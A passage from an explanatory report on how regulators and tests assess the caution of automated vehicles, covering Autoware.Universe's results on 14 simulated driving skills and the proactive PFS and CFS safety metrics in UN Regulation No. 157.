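Regulators could act early on the school buses because the law already had a simple rule for that phenomenon. A camera on the bus can record whether a car remained stopped, so nobody needs to calculate TTC or prove that a particular child was in danger. For a queue of cars outside a school, the law sets a speed limit, but any further caution is a matter of judgement. Developers who want regulators to assess caution in such places would have to propose rules that are as easy to check, such as a maximum speed beside vehicles that hide the pavement.

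### How a current test scores caution

One recent test measures caution, but this measurement does not affect the result. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, a freely available Level 4 driving system, on 14 driving skills in simulation in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They acknowledge that it may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's.

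For each skill, they sort possible test cases by risk. When another car cuts in, for example, the risk level depends on how the required braking compares with that of human drivers in recorded cut-ins. High-risk cases require braking seen in fewer than 1% of those events. They treat cases beyond anything observed in human drivers as infeasible and exclude them. They run every remaining case three times. A collision in any run fails the case, and one failed case fails the skill.

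They also classify the car's behaviour on a five-step scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative. For most skills, they do this separately for the periods before and after the other road user enters the car's path. The table shows the results for three skills.

| Skill | Cases | Collisions | Behaviour before the other road user enters the path | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | 61% normal, 38% conservative, 1% assertive | pass |
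| Pedestrian crossing elsewhere | 33 | 79% | 21% aggressive | fail |
| Vehicle drifting in from the next lane | 36 | 0% | 51% aggressive, 15% assertive, 34% conservative or ultra-conservative | pass |

Autoware passed six of the 14 skills. The difference between the first two rows is notable because the girl in Santa Monica also crossed away from a crosswalk. Autoware may slow down for the marked crossing itself, which would mean that it responds to that one phenomenon and has no comparable response for the rest of the street. In the second row, it behaved aggressively beforehand in every case that did not end in a collision.

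The third row shows that Autoware drove aggressively before the encroachment in half of the cases and still passed, because the test requires only that no collision occurs. NHTSA's question about appropriate caution concerns this period before the encroachment. The test already produces the information needed to answer it, so a stricter version could also require normal or conservative behaviour during that period.

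Excluding infeasible cases can also hide a lack of caution. Li, Sifakis and colleagues had good reason to object to tests that no vehicle could pass, but whether a case is feasible depends partly on the car's own speed. By the calculation above, braking could not have handled the girl's appearance at 17 mph but could have at 15 mph. If testers judge feasibility after the car has set its speed, a fast approach removes the hardest cases from the test.

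In a second test, Liu and colleagues had Autoware drive whole trips through simulated traffic in which dangerous manoeuvres were deliberately made more frequent than in real traffic, then corrected the results for that frequency. Autoware crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. This test can measure the benefits of caution, because a car that approaches hidden areas slowly should crash less, but only if the simulation includes hidden areas with people in them.

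### A proactive measure in UN Regulation No. 157

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, which covers automated lane keeping, already contains a measure that responds before a conflict. The regulation gives two models of a competent and careful human driver to help authorities decide which collisions the system has to prevent. The second model uses this early measure, the Proactive Fuzzy Surrogate Safety Metric (PFS), alongside the Critical Fuzzy Surrogate Safety Metric (CFS). Both range from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe).

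PFS asks whether the car could stop if the vehicle in front braked hard. It compares the gap, minus a 2-metre reserve, with two distances:

d_safe = v₁τ + v₁²/(2 · 4) − v₂²/(2 · 7) + 2

d_unsafe = v₁τ + v₁²/(2 · 6) − v₂²/(2 · 7)

v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles in metres per second, and τ is a reaction time of 0.75 seconds. The rear vehicle brakes comfortably at 4 m/s² in the first formula and fully at 6 m/s² in the second, while the front vehicle brakes at 7 m/s². PFS is 0 above d_safe, 1 below d_unsafe, and changes linearly in between. CFS assumes that the front vehicle keeps its speed, so it rises only when the vehicles are about to collide.

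If only PFS is above zero, the model driver brakes at PFS × 4 m/s². Once CFS also rises above zero, braking increases from 4 towards 6 m/s². The next table applies the formulas to a car travelling at a constant 100 km/h when another cuts in ahead at 90 km/h.

| Gap | TTC | PFS | CFS | Model driver's braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 28.8 s | 0 | 0 | none |
| 60 m | 21.6 s | 0.49 | 0 | 1.9 m/s² |
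| 30 m | 10.8 s | 1 | 0 | 4 m/s² |
| 2.5 m | 0.9 s | 1 | 1 | 6 m/s² |

At 30 metres, TTC is far above any usual threshold, yet the model driver is already braking firmly. The regulation therefore gives authorities a formula that reflects how a careful driver reacts before a collision is imminent.

However, the annex offers the models as guidance for only three situations, in which another vehicle cuts in, leaves the lane to reveal an obstacle, or brakes suddenly. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes these as motorway events. PFS is early in the same way as time headway, since it uses only distances, speeds and assumed braking rates. It requires a detected vehicle ahead, and with the same inputs it would have the same value outside a school as on an otherwise empty motorway. The annex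 allows for additional parameters such as road friction and lighting, but neither formula includes them.

Regulators are still revising the text. A British proposal from May 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists as under formal review, would require manufacturers to report critical incidents to the approval authority. The usefulness of these reports would depend on how "critical" was defined. If the definition required a collision or a low time-to-collision, manufacturers would not have to report a car that drove past a stopped school bus while no child was crossing.
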